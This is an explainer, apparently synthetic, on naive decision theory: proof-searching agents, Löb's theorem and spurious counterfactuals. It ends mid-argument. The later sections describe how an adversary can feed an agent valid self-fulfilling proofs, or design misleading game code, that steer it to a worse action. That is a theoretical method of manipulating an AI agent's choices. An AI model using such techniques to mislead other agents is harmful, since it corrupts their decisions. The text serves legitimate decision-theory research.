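# Naive decision theory: choosing by provable utility and trusting a given payoff matrix

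## Background: programs that play games and prove things about code

Naive decision theory (NDT) is a rule for computer programs to choose actions by formal proof. For each available action x, the program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if my output is x, then my payoff is u", and it outputs the action with the largest proved u. The rule comes from a small literature, mostly forum posts from 2010 to 2015, whose contributors tried to turn philosophical theories of rational choice into programs precise enough to prove theorems about. Understanding this work requires only basic game theory and mathematical logic.

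### The tournament

Patrick LaVictoire, posting as "orthonormal" on the forum LessWrong, named the rule in March 2012, in the first part of *Decision Theories*. He set it in an imaginary tournament where programmers submit programs to play one-on-one in games that are not announced beforehand. In each game, the two programs choose separately among several options, and each programmer's winnings depend only on the two outputs. Both programs can read each other's source code and that of the game. Neither program keeps any data between rounds or rewrites itself. Each has its own supply of random numbers, so it can randomise among its options.

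Each programmer in this contest tries to maximize expected winnings per round. There are enough prizes for everyone, so beating the opponent has no value in itself. Some entrants are test cases, such as a program that always cooperates or a predictor of the kind described below. Exact copies of a programmer's own entry may also appear. A program cannot determine whether it is the copy or the original, but the programmer collects only what the original wins.

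This setup is deliberately artificial. An agent in the real world can't be sure that its perceptions and memories are accurate, and LaVictoire wanted to exclude such problems and focus on the choice itself.

The second part of *Decision Theories* adds notation. X is the program being analysed, Y is its opponent, and G is the game code, which runs both and computes each programmer's payoff. G gives X its own code, the code of Y, and whether X is player 1 or player 2. Y receives the corresponding inputs. When X outputs x and Y outputs y, X's programmer receives U(x, y) and Y's programmer receives V(x, y).

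A commenter under the first post correctly objected that no program can be the best one in such a contest. For any candidate Z, somebody can write an opponent that reads its adversary's code, defects if that code is Z, and cooperates otherwise. Z does worse than any other program against a population of such opponents. In a note to the second part, LaVictoire responded by restricting the question to fair problems, in which payoffs depend only on what the agents output, not on how they arrive at it. His analysis excludes opponents that defect against Z just because it is Z, since they don't meaningfully play for their own listed payoffs.

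### Payoffs and equilibria

A payoff matrix lists U(x, y) for every pair of outputs, usually with V(x, y) beside it. One option dominates another if it gives higher utility whatever the opponent does, and an option that dominates all the others is a dominant strategy.

Many games have no dominant strategy. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the best throw depends on the other player's throw. The standard notion for such games is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by switching alone. A strategy may be mixed, meaning that the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If mixed strategies are allowed, every game with finitely many options has at least one equilibrium. In the equilibrium of Rock, Paper, Scissors, both players throw each shape with probability one third.

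LaVictoire treats an equilibrium strategy as a decent fallback for a program that can't work out anything better. It gives X limited protection. Y cannot raise its own payoff by departing from the equilibrium, but it may still lower X's payoff by accepting a lower one itself. A game can also have several equilibria of unequal value, and the definition doesn't determine which one to play. Finally, an equilibrium strategy can fail to exploit a weak opponent. If Y's code makes it always throw Rock, X should read the code and throw Paper, which wins every round, while the equilibrium mixture only breaks even.

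### Three games

The simplest game has one player. X receives $1 for outputting a and $10 for outputting b, and no opponent affects the result.

The second is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each program either cooperates (C) or defects (D). A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each player gets the most by defecting against a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, still less from mutual defection, and the least by cooperating with a defector. A commenter on *Decision Theories* suggested the payoffs 11, 10, 1 and 0, which fit this order. The first number in each cell is X's payoff and the second is Y's.

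| | Y outputs C | Y outputs D |
|---|---|---|
| X outputs C | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| X outputs D | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection dominates because a player who defects gets 11 instead of 10 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 1, although both would get 10 if they cooperated.

The third game is Newcomb's problem. In the usual story, a very reliable predictor sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and the predictor has put the million in only if it predicted one-boxing. In the version for programs, the sums are smaller and the predictor is an opponent P. If P can deduce from X's code that X will take one box, it outputs 1, which fills the opaque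 box. Otherwise it outputs 2 and leaves the box empty. The table gives only X's payoffs, but P also has payoffs, which reward it for matching X's choice.

| | P outputs 1 (box full) | P outputs 2 (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| X outputs 1 (one box) | 100 | 0 |
| X outputs 2 (both boxes) | 101 | 1 |

X's payoffs are in the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and two-boxing dominates for the same reason. Yet a program that follows dominance gets 1, while a program that P can easily identify as a one-boxer gets 100. Philosophers have long disagreed about what a person should do here. Those who favor taking both boxes point out that the contents are already fixed. LaVictoire considers one-boxing one sign of a better decision theory. This setting provides some support for his view, because P's move depends on X's code and the programmer chooses that code.

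### Proofs about programs

A program that exploits an opponent's code needs an inference module to draw conclusions from it. In LaVictoire's version, the module takes a statement and returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and it is valid if its "true" and "false" answers are always correct. A theorem prover that stops after a set time could serve as one.

A theorem prover works inside a formal system, which has a precise language, axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules, so a machine can check it without interpreting the statements. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction.

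Statements in PA are only about whole numbers, but programs are finite texts, and we can assign every text a number, called its Gödel number. The record of a halting run is also a finite text, so "X outputs a" becomes the arithmetical claim that some number encodes a run of X ending in a. If X halts with output a, PA can prove it, since the proof only needs to go through the record step by step. Similarly, "φ has a proof" becomes the claim that some number encodes a proof of φ, which logicians write as □φ.

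### Programs that contain their own description

X needs its own source code as well as Y's, and G doesn't supply it. The programmer can arrange this by quining, a trick named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program consists of working code and a stored string that contains the text of that code. When the program runs, the working code prints its own text from the string, then adds the string again in quotation marks. The result is the program's complete source, which the program can then analyse like any other text. Kleene's recursion theorem generalises the trick. For any computation on source code, there is a program that performs it on its own source code. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart for formulas. For any property of Gödel numbers that PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has the property.

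Game theorists used quining in this way well before the forum posts. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee with a program it calls CliqueBot, which cooperates if and only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own. CliqueBot cooperates with its copies and defectors cannot exploit it, but two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs even trivially. An agent that reasoned about what the opponent's code does, instead of comparing texts, might cooperate more widely.

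### What no inference module can do

Quining is enough to show that such reasoning has a limit. Let M be any inference module that always answers "true", "false" or "unknown". A program Q can obtain its own source code, ask M whether Q outputs a, and then output b if M answers "true" and a otherwise. If M answers "true", Q outputs b, and if M answers "false", Q outputs a, so both answers are wrong. A valid M must therefore answer "unknown". Q then outputs a, which M failed to infer but anyone who knows M's answer can work out.

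This is related to Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states the limit in terms of proof: any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, has some statement it can neither prove nor refute. A module can still deduce the outputs of a great many programs. But LaVictoire warns that the hard case can come up in ordinary play, because X may be trying to deduce Y's output while Y is trying to deduce X's. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, where each program tries to do the opposite of what the other predicts, the two are very close to M and Q.

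### "If" in formal logic

NDT searches for conditional statements. In a formal system, "if P then Q" is the material conditional, which is false when P is true and Q is false, and true in every other case. So it is true whenever P is false, whether or not Q is true.

A material conditional counts as true whenever its first half is false. This convention makes sense of general claims such as "for every whole number n, if n is greater than 10, then n is greater than 5". That claim is true only if every instance is true, including n = 3, where both halves are false, and n = 7, where only the first half is false. The material conditional does not express what would happen if things were otherwise, as some everyday English conditionals do. For example, suppose a program whose entire code is "output b" plays the one-player game. Because it never outputs a, "if its output is a, its payoff is $1"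 and "if its output is a, its payoff is $1,000" are both true of it.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, also matters for agents that search for proofs about themselves. LaVictoire later wrote an introduction to it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the theorem interests him because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about.

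Let S be a formal system that includes PA, and let □C be the statement that C is provable in S. Löb's theorem states that if S proves □C → C, then S proves C.

A sound system can prove □C → C only when it can also prove C, even though whatever it proves is true. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* attributes this limit to how □C refers to proofs. □C means that some number encodes a proof of C, and the axioms do not exclude "nonstandard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number and could encode a proof with infinitely many steps.

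In the discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, LaVictoire takes C to be "2 + 2 = 5". Since S refutes 2 + 2 = 5, the conditional "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5" amounts to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable". If S proved that, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5. So a consistent S cannot prove that it is consistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. One can add the consistency of a system as an axiom, but this creates a new system. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1, and so on, and no system in the series proves its own consistency.

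Löb's theorem can also show that a sentence is provable. The logician Leon Henkin had asked about a sentence H that asserts its own provability, so that PA proves H equivalent to □H. PA therefore proves □H → H, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes, Löb's theorem immediately implies that H is provable, and true.

The proof needs three facts about provability, which Löb himself isolated:

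- (i) if S proves A, then S proves □A;
- (ii) S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- (iii) S proves □A → □□A.

Suppose S proves □C → C. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that S proves equivalent to □L → C. In effect, L means "if I am provable, then C". S can then prove the following.

1. L → (□L → C), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □L → (□□L → □C), from line 1 by (i) and two uses of (ii).
3. □L → □C, from line 2, because (iii) supplies □□L.
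4. □L → C, from line 3 and the supposition that □C → C.
5. L, since line 4 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
6. □L, from line 5 by (i).
7. C, from lines 4 and 6.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drew a version of this argument as a comic strip in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* (2008), and Yudkowsky added a puzzle based on a common misreading. PA proves □(□C → C) → □C, with the box around the premise. The misreading is that the argument derives C from the assumption □C → C, so (□C → C) → C is also a theorem. By the rules for the material conditional, that would make every unprovable statement true, including 2 = 1. The misreading fails at line 6, because fact (i) applies only to what S proves outright, and here S has only derived L from an assumption.

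An actual program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so it has to stop at some maximum proof length. Barasz and colleagues point out that Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of bounded length, and that with a large enough bound their results for idealised agents also hold for programs that always halt.

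## The naive agent: its algorithm and how it behaves when it works

In *Decision Theories*, LaVictoire introduces NDT as the most obvious thing to do with an inference module. X has possible outputs x₁ to xₙ, and it takes three steps:

1. For each xᵢ, try to prove a statement of the form "if X outputs xᵢ, then U = uᵢ" for some number uᵢ.
2. If this succeeds for every xᵢ, output the one with the largest uᵢ.
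3. If it fails for any xᵢ, output a Nash equilibrium strategy.

If either program randomises, uᵢ is the expected payoff. Step 1 is an open-ended search, since the module has to find the number as well as the proof. This is harder than answering "true", "false" or "unknown", but LaVictoire thinks it is possible, because mathematicians solve open-ended problems all the time. A crude module could go through every proof up to some maximum length and pick out those that end in a statement of the right form.

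LaVictoire also describes step 1 as assuming that X outputs xᵢ and then deducing the value of U. In ordinary logic this is equivalent to proving the conditional, because any derivation of U = uᵢ from the assumption yields a proof of the conditional, and vice versa. A commenter thought the two procedures were different.

X needs both players' payoffs in table form to find an equilibrium in step 3, whereas step 1 needs only the game code. The rule may therefore be less safe than it looks, even though X seems to do no worse than equilibrium play when its search fails.

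### Slepnev's agent

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as "cousin_it", had described a very similar agent in 2010, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. In his setting, a deterministic program, world(), calls another deterministic program, agent(), and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U", then returns the A corresponding to the largest U it has found.

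Slepnev wanted to explain how a deterministic program "could" do something other than what it does. His agent returns only one action, but its proofs give a list of actions, each with a payoff, and the agent chooses from that list.

Unlike NDT, this agent doesn't need a proof for every action. It compares only the payoffs it has proved. Slepnev suggested in the comments that it could return a random action or zero if it has proved none.

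The two rules can disagree when X proves payoffs for only some actions, and neither way of handling a missing proof is better in general. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, Y cooperates if X does, but answers defection with a move that depends on a calculation too long for X to follow. X can prove "if X outputs C, then U = 10" but can't prove a definite payoff for D. Slepnev's agent cooperates and gets 10, while NDT falls back on the equilibrium, defects, and gets 1 or 11. In a second game, Y defects if X cooperates and answers defection as before. X can now prove only "if X outputs C, then U = 0", so Slepnev's agent cooperates and gets 0, while NDT defects and gets at least 1.

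Later versions differ on the same point. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an agent, attributed to Slepnev, that waits until it has a proof for every action, as NDT does. The paper's assumptions guarantee that these proofs exist, so the agent needs no fallback. The algorithm in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that PA proves to lead to the outcome under consideration. If no such proof exists for any outcome, it returns the first policy on its list. Both papers replace the length limit with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a statement has a proof of any length.

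### The running examples

The table shows what NDT does if its search finds the intended conditionals, which reflect how the game works. The search can also find valid proofs of misleading conditionals. "C → 10" means "if X outputs C, then U = 10". In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

| Game | Conditionals X proves | Output | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player, $1 or $10 | a → 1, b → 10 | b | 10 |
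| Rock, Paper, Scissors against a program that always throws Rock | Rock → 0, Paper → 1, Scissors → −1 | Paper | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that always cooperates | C → 10, D → 11 | D | 11 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy | C → 10, D → 1 | C | 10 |
| Newcomb's problem | 1 → 100, 2 → 1 | 1 (one box) | 100 |

In the one-player game, the proofs follow the game code. G calls X and returns 1 if the output is a, so assuming that X outputs a leads to U = 1. X doesn't need to know how its own code works. Against the Rock player, X first proves that Y outputs Rock, then works out the payoff of each throw. The unconditional cooperator's code doesn't depend on what X does, so X defects and gets a payoff of 11.

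When X plays an exact copy of itself, G calls the same program twice. Suppose both calls receive the same input, so that it makes no difference which player is which. Then X can prove that the two outputs are equal without knowing what they are. U is therefore 10 if X outputs C and 1 if it outputs D, so X cooperates, and so does the copy.

A commenter on Slepnev's post worried that two such agents would never finish, because each would have to simulate the other. Slepnev replied that his agent never calls itself. It only lists proofs up to its maximum length, and a proof that two calls return the same value can be short even if the calls take a long time to run.

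Newcomb's problem works the same way in Slepnev's version. His world() calls agent() once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to work out the payment, so the prediction is another run of the agent. The agent can prove from the code of world() alone that one-boxing yields 1,000,000 and two-boxing yields 1,000. LaVictoire's predictor P deduces X's output instead of running X, so X must also prove that P's deduction will match its choice. If it can, it derives the conditionals in the table. X has no proof of "if X outputs 2, then U = 101", so its comparison leaves out the 101 that the dominance argument relies on.

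### Why the agent gets the payoff it proved

X outputs only one action, so most of the conditionals it proves have a false antecedent. Slepnev pointed out that the agent acts on the conditional with the largest U, which makes that conditional's antecedent true. If the formal system proves only truths, the agent receives that U.

A commenter extended this into an argument that Slepnev's agent must take one box. Call its actual output x and the other action y.

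1. The agent picks the largest utility it has proved, so it has proved no utility for y that exceeds the largest one for x.
2. A consistent system proves only one utility for x. It can also prove that the output is x, so two different utilities would contradict each other.
3. If the system proved two different utilities for y, it would also prove that the output is not y. Every conditional about y would then be provable, including one with a higher utility than x has, contrary to line 1.
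4. So each action has exactly one provable utility. These are 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, and the agent takes one box.

The agent can't use this argument itself, because the argument assumes that the agent's formal system is consistent, and the system cannot prove that by Gödel's second theorem. The length limit must also leave room for the extra proofs in line 3. The argument only works for an agent that compares everything it can prove, so it doesn't protect an NDT agent whose module stops at the first number it finds for each action.

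### Cooperation without a causal model

Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, judges an action only by what it causes. In Soares and Fallenstein's analysis of the exact copy, a causal reasoner gives the copy some fixed probability p of cooperating, because X's move doesn't cause the copy's move. With the payoffs used here, cooperation is worth 10p and defection 10p + 1. Defection is worth 1 more whatever p is, so both copies defect and each gets 1. The calculation gives weight to cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, although identical deterministic programs with identical inputs can't make different moves.

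NDT avoids this without any theory of what causes what. It derives what follows from "X outputs C", which includes the copy's output. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Vladimir Nesov, 2010) describes such agents as controlling programs whose output is fixed. A program like world() has a fixed output because it takes no parameters. It also contains no variable marked as the agent's choice, so the agent has to infer how the result depends on its action.

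One comment on Slepnev's post gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which world() never calls the agent by name. It calls agent1() to fill the box and agent2() to work out the payment, while the agent knows its own code as agent3(). If the agent can prove that all three return the same value, it still takes one box. Benson-Tilsen gives this ability to recognise copies as the reason for studying conditionals about the agent's own output, since in simple games one could just work out what each fixed action would bring. Soares and Fallenstein also see an advantage in not having to tell the agent where it is in its environment. The problem is still difficult, though, because the agent has to identify every copy and variant by proof.

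NDT is appealing because an agent following one short rule exploits a constant player, cooperates with a copy and takes one box. But Slepnev warned in the comments that the cooperation depends on symmetry. If the payoffs differ even slightly between the players, the two agents maximise different quantities, and X can no longer infer that their outputs match. To prove that Y will cooperate, X would have to show that Y won't find a proof of a higher payoff for defecting, which amounts to assuming that Y's formal system is consistent.

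Good proofs don't guarantee a good result against every opponent either. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. Against a copy of itself, the agent proves that 5 is the largest number that pays, and both get $5. Against a program that always writes 9, it proves that only 1 pays anything, so it gets $1 and the opponent gets $9. As Slepnev noted in 2010, a programmer who expects to face this agent should therefore submit "write 9" rather than a copy of the agent.

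### Provable payoffs and expected payoffs

Decision theory usually ranks options by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that an option's expected utility depends on the probabilities and utilities of its possible outcomes. An NDT agent assigns no probabilities to what it doesn't know.

Suppose that in Rock, Paper, Scissors Y computes a very remote digit of π, throws Scissors if it is 7, and otherwise throws Rock. Suppose also that any proof of the digit's value would exceed X's length limit. A player who gives each digit probability 1/10 will throw Paper, with an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. NDT can't prove a payoff for any of its three throws, so it plays the equilibrium mixture, which averages 0. If the digit is 3, then "if X outputs Paper, then U = 1" is true, but it doesn't affect NDT's choice because NDT can't prove it.

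NDT can still prove statements that involve chance. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent, Y, in the Prisoner's Dilemma that makes the same move as the agent, X, 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. If this rule is explicit in Y's code, NDT can prove expected payoffs of 8 for cooperating (0.8 × 10) and 3 for defecting (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11), and it cooperates. The 80% is a fact about Y's code and doesn't reflect any uncertainty on X's part. Their algorithm looks for proofs of a definite outcome, which they acknowledge causes trouble in random environments.

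One commenter on Slepnev's post tried to add uncertainty to the proofs. The agent would prove statements such as "if S is true and agent() = A, then world() = U", where S is an unproved assumption, and give more weight to statements with shorter assumptions. Slepnev answered that S could be "false", which would make every payoff provable.

### The name and its other uses

Slepnev credits Nesov's "ambient control" as a source for his agent. That idea drew on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), which drew on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Dai's original UDT uses probabilities. As Benson-Tilsen summarises it, the agent considers each policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, and picks the one with the highest expected utility, given that its algorithm always follows that policy. Slepnev's version replaces this expectation with a proof. According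 to a comment under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, the versions with time limits came first, and the oracle came later to remove the arbitrary limit.

LaVictoire called his version an early candidate for UDT. He knew others had used "naive decision theory" for other things but thought none of those uses had stuck, and he invited readers to vote on whether to keep the name.

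Two commenters under his post used the phrase differently. One applied it to the programmer, who estimates how likely each possible opponent is and submits the program with the highest expected utility against that mixture. The other applied it to what applied mathematicians do in practice. Their program doesn't analyse its own code, but replaces it with a symbol wherever it occurs and calculates the payoff for each possible output. LaVictoire replied that a program which substitutes for its own output belongs with causal and timeless decision theory, whereas NDT, in his sense, analyses the whole round, including its own code. NDT remained a candidate for UDT until Benja Fallenstein, whom Slepnev credits in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), pointed out that valid proofs could lead such an agent to choose badly.

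## Spurious counterfactuals: how valid proofs lead to a bad choice

Fallenstein made this point in a comment under one of Slepnev's posts. Slepnev raised it on a decision theory mailing list. LaVictoire read it there and built the first part of *Decision Theories* around it. His example is the one-player game, with $1 for a and $10 for b. The table shows two series of statements that X might prove, and what X does as a result.

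| | Intended series | Misleading series |
|---|---|---|
| About its own output | nothing | X outputs a |
| About a | if X outputs a, then U = 1 | if X outputs a, then U = 1 |
| About b | if X outputs b, then U = 10 | if X outputs b, then U = 0 |
| X's output | b | a |

Every statement in the misleading series is true. X outputs a, and a pays $1. "If X outputs b, then U = 0" is a material conditional with a false antecedent, so it is also true. X compares 1 with 0 and outputs a, as it proved it would. Both series are consistent, so logic alone doesn't determine which one X will follow.

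X could still prove "if X outputs b, then U = 10" from the game code, but it may never reach that proof if its module stops at the first number it finds for b.

LaVictoire calls the conditional about b a spurious counterfactual. A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if something were different. This one appears to describe the result of choosing b, but it is true only because X doesn't output b.

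A spurious counterfactual can only be about an action X doesn't take, because X gets whatever payoff a valid module proved for the action it takes. A harmful mistake must also make an alternative look worse than it is. If X had proved that b pays $1,000, it would have output b, and the module would have proved a falsehood, which a valid module can't do. The LessWrong page *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines them as spuriously low evaluations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling.

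The table shows that the misleading series is possible, but not that X would find it. X would have to prove "X outputs a" while still choosing its output, and Löb's theorem provides a way to do this.

### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example comes from Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. An agent A can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The universe is a program U that returns 5 if A outputs 5 and 10 if A outputs 10. Each program has access to the other's source code. A works as follows:

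1. Search for a set time for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5, then U = x, and if A outputs 10, then U = y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

If the search is long enough, A always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to find no proof with x greater than y, so that A takes the $10. To see why, let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5, then U = 5, and if A outputs 10, then U = 0".

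1. Suppose that P has a proof within the reach of A's search. The search then finds a proof with x greater than y, and A outputs 5.
2. U returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. A doesn't output 10, which makes the second half of P true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the code of A and U alone, so A's formal system can prove □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
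6. A finds a proof of P and outputs 5.

In line 1, we suppose only that P has a proof, not that P is true. Each step is valid, although the result sounds circular, as Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge. A takes the $5 because it can prove that the $10 is worth little, and it can prove this because it takes the $5. More time to think doesn't help. Experience doesn't help either, because A never takes the $10 and so never observes its payoff.

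The same argument can't make A take the $10. A takes the $10 only if it finds no proof in favour of the $5, so a proof that the $10 pays more has no effect. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by building in this asymmetry.

The asymmetry is natural, though. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, uses the word "meliorizer" for an agent that abandons its fallback action only if it can prove that another action pays more. A is a meliorizer whose fallback is taking the $10.

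Fallenstein contrasts meliorizers with satisficers. A satisficer looks for a proof that some action reaches a fixed goal, such as U ≥ 7, and takes that action. With that goal, it can only justify taking the $10. It relies only on a conditional about the action it takes, which a valid module can't get wrong. The problem arises when an agent compares actions, because it then needs a payoff for an action it won't take. The meliorizer fails even though it doesn't try to prove that its choice is optimal. This counts against the idea, which Fallenstein considers, that realistic agents might avoid the problem because they can rarely prove any action optimal.

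Satisficing avoids the error, but it doesn't replace NDT. With the goal U ≥ 4, a satisficer could take either bill, and with the goal U ≥ 11 it would find no proof. To set the goal well, the programmer would already have to know roughly what the best action pays.

### Slepnev's proof supplier

When LaVictoire wrote his post, he suspected that opponents could exploit the problem. If X's source code were public before the tournament, other programmers might write programs that caused X to find spurious counterfactuals about every move except the one they wanted it to make. He imagined an opponent whose code contained, somewhere X's search would find it, something like Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability. Nesov doubted this because he didn't see how anyone could make X find the spurious proof before the genuine one.

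Slepnev then found a way to do this with an agent that accepts proofs from outside. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the agent A takes a text as input and checks whether it is a valid proof of a statement of the form "if A outputs a, then U = u, and if A outputs anything else, then U ≤ u". Such a statement amounts to a claim that a is the best action. If the proof is valid, A outputs a. Otherwise, A solves the problem in its own way. The utility is 5 if A outputs 1 and 10 if it outputs anything else.

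Suppose somebody wants A to output 1. They can't write out a suitable proof directly, because it would have to describe what A does when given that same proof, and so would have to contain its own full text plus additional text. Slepnev therefore uses a short program, Q, to generate the proof. The proof can mention Q without quoting what Q returns.

Let T be the statement "if A outputs 1 when given Q's result, then U = 5, and if A outputs anything else, then U ≤ 5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of T, and returns it. T refers to Q and Q refers to T, which quining makes possible. The argument then runs as before:

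1. If T has a proof, Q finds one and passes it to A.
2. A confirms that the proof is valid and outputs 1.
3. The game pays 5, so the first half of T is true. The second half is true because its antecedent is false.
4. So if T is provable, T is true. The formal system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it proves T.
5. Q therefore finds a proof of T, and A outputs 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

A checked the proof, and it was valid. Putting any other action and its actual payoff into T gives a new Q that leads A to take that action instead. Slepnev concludes that it isn't enough for an agent's inference module to return only valid arguments, since valid arguments can lead the agent to choose any action.

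In the comments, Nesov said the danger arises because Q accepts only the spurious argument, ignoring any natural one, and A acts on whatever Q returns. Line 1 would fail for an ordinary search, which would accept either kind of proof and so might stop at another one before reaching T.

Q also takes exponential time because it goes through every proof in order. Slepnev asked whether a program could construct the proof directly. A commenter, gRR, suggested joining three parts: a proof that T holds if Q's result is a valid proof of T, a proof that Q's result is valid, and T itself. This was only a sketch, and Slepnev said he had first tried to build Q directly and failed.

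### gRR's misleading game

Slepnev's agent fails because it trusts a badly behaved module. LaVictoire asked in the comments whether a better module would be safe. In this version, A itself goes through proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that shows some action to be best. Slepnev didn't know whether somebody could write the game so that a particular spurious proof comes first, and gRR made several attempts to settle the question.

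In one of them, the game searches for a proof that action 1 pays 5 and every other action pays at most 5. If it finds one, it pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else, which makes the statement true. Löb's theorem then shows that the statement is provable. But gRR noticed that this reasoning doesn't depend on the agent, so the game would have these payoffs whoever played it, and an agent that chose 1 would be right. To mislead the agent, a game needs some other action that would have paid more.

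The last attempt avoids this by making the game search for a proof about A. It looks for a proof of "A outputs 1" in PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent, up to some very large length N. If it finds one, it pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. If not, it pays 10 for action 2 and 0 for anything else. An agent that outputs 2 gets 10, since PA+1 is sound and can't prove that this agent outputs 1. An agent that outputs 1 gets 5 at most. A should therefore output 2, but gRR argued that it outputs 1:

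1. Suppose the game's search succeeds. The game then pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else.
2. The search is a finite computation, so PA can verify that it succeeds. PA therefore proves that action 1 is best.
3. If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that some other action is best.
4. A's search therefore ends with a proof in favour of action 1, and A outputs 1.
5. PA+1 can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if "A outputs 1" is provable, then A outputs 1. By Löb's theorem, it proves that A outputs 1.

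*Decision Theories* treats this as a proof that malicious game code can mislead an NDT agent with a good inference module. But Slepnev questioned line 3, and his objection looks correct. Suppose A outputs 2 and gets 0. Then "if A outputs 2, then U = 0, and otherwise U ≤ 0" is true, and according to it, action 2 is best. "If A outputs 1, then U = 5, and otherwise U ≤ 5" is also true, so PA could prove both without being inconsistent.

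Inspecting the game code doesn't rule this case out, because the game does pay 0 for action 2 when its search succeeds. The case would make PA+1 inconsistent, since PA+1 would prove both that A outputs 1 and that it outputs 2. But PA+1 can't prove its own consistency, so line 5 can't rule the case out on those grounds. gRR didn't reply to the objection in that thread. The posted argument therefore leaves open whether this game misleads A.

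Even a repaired version would need an unusual game, in which two agents that both output 1 could get different payoffs depending on whether PA+1 has a short enough proof of what each one does. Such a game is therefore not a fair problem in LaVictoire's sense.

### Search order and proof length

In an easy game, an agent that no one is trying to mislead finds the genuine conditionals first. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent without the built-in asymmetry. It looks for any proof about what each action pays, starting with the shortest, and then takes the better action. This agent takes the $10 because the proofs that follow directly from the code of U are very short.

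But a genuine proof gets longer as the game gets more complicated, while a spurious proof hardly does. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev adds a long computation to the branch of the game that pays 10, without changing the payoff. A genuine proof that the other action is better than action 1 must then follow the whole computation. The spurious proof in favour of action 1 can ignore that branch, because the game never enters it. The spurious proof therefore stays about as long as before and may become the shorter of the two.

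A programmer could unintentionally lead the module to the spurious proof by having it start with actions that are likely to have short proofs, which is a reasonable search order. Slepnev adds that if the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose correctly because of a spurious proof. A good result in one game is therefore weak evidence that the agent reasoned well.

It is unclear how an agent could recognise a spurious proof. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) distinguishes "silly" counterfactuals from "serious" ones, but Slepnev says he can't define the difference exactly. A commenter suggested that "if P then Q" is silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q. Slepnev answered that someone could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and so use Löb's theorem to make this criterion fail. Any guarantee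 of good behaviour would then depend on the exact order in which the agent lists proofs, and he knew of no way to reason formally about that.

Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that if a system proves both "if P then Q" and "if P then not Q", and one proof is much shorter, the shorter proof should give the genuine counterfactual. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this gives the wrong answer. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent searches for a proof, up to length n, that action 1 yields 10. It takes action 1 if it finds such a proof and action 2 otherwise.

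PA is consistent, so one would expect action 1 to pay 10. Yet PA has a short proof of "if A outputs 1, then U = 0":

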